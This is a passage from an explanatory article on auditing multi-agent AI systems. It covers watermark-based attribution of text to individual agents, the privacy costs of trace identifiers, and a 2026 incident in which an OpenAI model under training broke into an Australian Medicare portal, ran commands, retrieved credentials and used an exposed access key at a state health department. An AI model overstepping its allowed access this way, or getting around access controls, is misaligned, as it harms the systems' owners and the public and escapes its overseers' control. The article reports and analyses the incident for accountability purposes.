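4. It assigns each segment to the agent whose key fits it best.

The tests used conversations among four, five or six agents, arranged in a star, a chain or a tree. Across these nine settings, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. Without any keys, two AI models assigned less than a third of the tokens correctly. Older watermarking methods, which also leave a pattern in the text, came much closer to the new method. With four agents, one older method scored between 83.3% and 84.2%, compared with 86.3% to 86.7% for the new one.

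In a second experiment, the researchers took records of failed tasks from another collection and tried to identify which agent had caused each failure. This is harder than identifying who wrote a passage. With the agents' names intact, three ways of analysing the new method's transcripts identified the responsible agent in 33.13% to 54.16% of cases. When the researchers removed all the names and used the hidden patterns to restore them, accuracy was 21.51% to 24.45%. When they removed the names and did not use the patterns, it was 0% to 4.17%.

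The patterns clearly helped, but the analysis still attributed the fault to the wrong agent, or to none, in more than three-quarters of cases. The results seem somewhat noisy, because one way of analysing the transcripts scored higher when the researchers had corrupted the boundaries between messages (37.00%) than when the transcripts were intact (33.13%).

The method cannot replace logging, even if it becomes more accurate. It identifies the author of a text, but the user with the wrong ticket needs to know about permissions, a handover and a purchase. The decisive message in that case might be a few fixed fields, such as "cabin: business". The software would then have few tokens to average, and the required format would leave the model almost no choice of words in which to embed a pattern.

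The method also recovers only the order in which the agents' passages appear in the final text, not which agents communicated with one another. Every agent must use the method as it writes, and someone has to keep the registry of keys. Extensive rewriting gradually erases the pattern. The researchers did not study forgery, and anyone who obtained an agent's key might be able to pass off other text as that agent's. The method seems best suited to long documents with several authors, such as a ten-page travel plan, where it could help establish whose agent wrote "you can cancel this ticket."

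### An identifier that joins records also tracks people

The identifiers that help an auditor can also help companies track the user. Suppose the agent books a flight, a hotel and a clinic appointment, all under "trip-77". If the airline and the clinic compared their logs, they could tell that the same person had used both, even if that person had given the clinic a different email address. A permanent user ID in the delegation chain would also connect this trip with the next one.

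Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that even without comparing logs, a company can learn from the context roughly how large the task is, which parties took part earlier, and how the steps relate to one another. For example, the airline could see which agency the user's agent had contacted. The draft calls these concerns "not theoretical", because the same kind of data in existing tracing systems is already used to profile accounts and plan attacks.

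It suggests several remedies, each of which makes an audit harder in some way.

| Remedy | What it hides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Record a hash instead of the content | The text of conversations and the output of tools | Someone must keep the content and be willing to produce it |
| Encrypt the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it | The link between the services' records | The parties must agree on an auditor, and the services cannot join the records themselves |
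| Use a different identifier for each service | The link between the services' records | Someone must keep a list that matches the identifiers |
| Replace the delegation chain with a meaningless code at a company's boundary | The parties that took part earlier | Only the company that created the code can decode it |

If R5 contained a hash instead of the words "business, any conditions", the agency could claim to have lost the original. And if a company registers a hashed record in a transparency log, the entry still reveals that something happened at that moment.

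The encryption has to produce a different string for each service. If software encrypted "trip-77" the same way every time, every service would receive the same string and could use it to track the user just as well as the original. With different strings, only the auditor can see that they belong together, so the auditor has a view of the user's dealings that no single company has. A dishonest or careless auditor would therefore be a much bigger privacy risk than any one of the services.

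Separate identifiers avoid this if nobody keeps the matching list, but then nobody can join the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore suggest them for services that do not need to correlate their records. The code at a company's boundary has a similar weakness in the flight case. If the agency replaces the chain before it contacts the airline, only the agency, which is the party at fault, can connect R4 to R6.

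For disputes between companies, encryption to an auditor is probably the best of these options, because a company under suspicion cannot stop others from joining the records. But a user who only wants to know what happened would have to apply to the auditor, and somebody would have to pay for that.

### What each side knew in the Medicare portal case

An incident in Australia shows how long the records of different services can go without being joined. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that one task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. During that task, the model got into a statistics portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's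 public health insurance scheme.

The dates below are in Australian time. Most come from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the access |
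| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

The government heard about the access 12 weeks after it happened and four weeks after OpenAI had documented it. If the agency had kept its server logs for only 60 days, it would have deleted its own evidence before the email arrived.

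OpenAI had the records all along, but it did not find the incident until it reviewed old training and testing runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was using AI models to examine about 50 petabytes of data for the review, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned to inform those affected even when its information was incomplete.

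OpenAI's account of its own records also changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI described a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. On 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access to government websites. The statement, as IT-Online quotes it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. In both accounts, OpenAI said the model did not access individual patients' records.

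Much less is public about what the government's records showed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The agency's staff confirmed the vulnerability themselves, but confirming a vulnerability does not show who exploited it or what they took.

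The government and OpenAI also described other contacts differently. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports the government's first account, in which Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's interactions with three other public bodies appeared to be "entirely normal". OpenAI later wrote that its agents had found an exposed access key at one of them, the Victorian health department, and used it to query a reporting system. It also wrote that they had tried and failed to get past access controls at another, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If the government saw only successful requests for public statistics, it could easily have considered them normal.

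Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, wrote on 25 September that neither side had released the agent's activity logs. He instead examined copies of the portal's code in the Internet Archive and found that it sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login. He suggested that the agent might simply have followed the site's own directions, and that the files it wrote might have been charts the portal generated automatically.

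OpenAI's statement three days later makes the innocent explanation less convincing, because running commands and retrieving credentials goes beyond reading a public page. But the archived code may well explain how the agent got in without a password. Martin also describes how Transluce used public records from a web-scanning service to trace related activity against the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites in May and June. All these records concern the same group of agents, but they shared no identifier, so people had to match them by date, target and technique.

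An audit context might have shortened that work. If the model's requests had carried a trace ID, OpenAI could have quoted it in the email, and Services Australia could have searched its server logs for it. The ID would not have raised an alarm in June unless the portal had been looking for such identifiers. The software that connects the model to the internet would have to add the ID, because a model that tries to get around access controls can't be relied on to label its requests.

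AI companies can report incidents faster even without shared identifiers. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in unintended ways. According to Kwon, this allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours. Australia is considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. If reporting were required, agencies that still had their logs would know when to search them.
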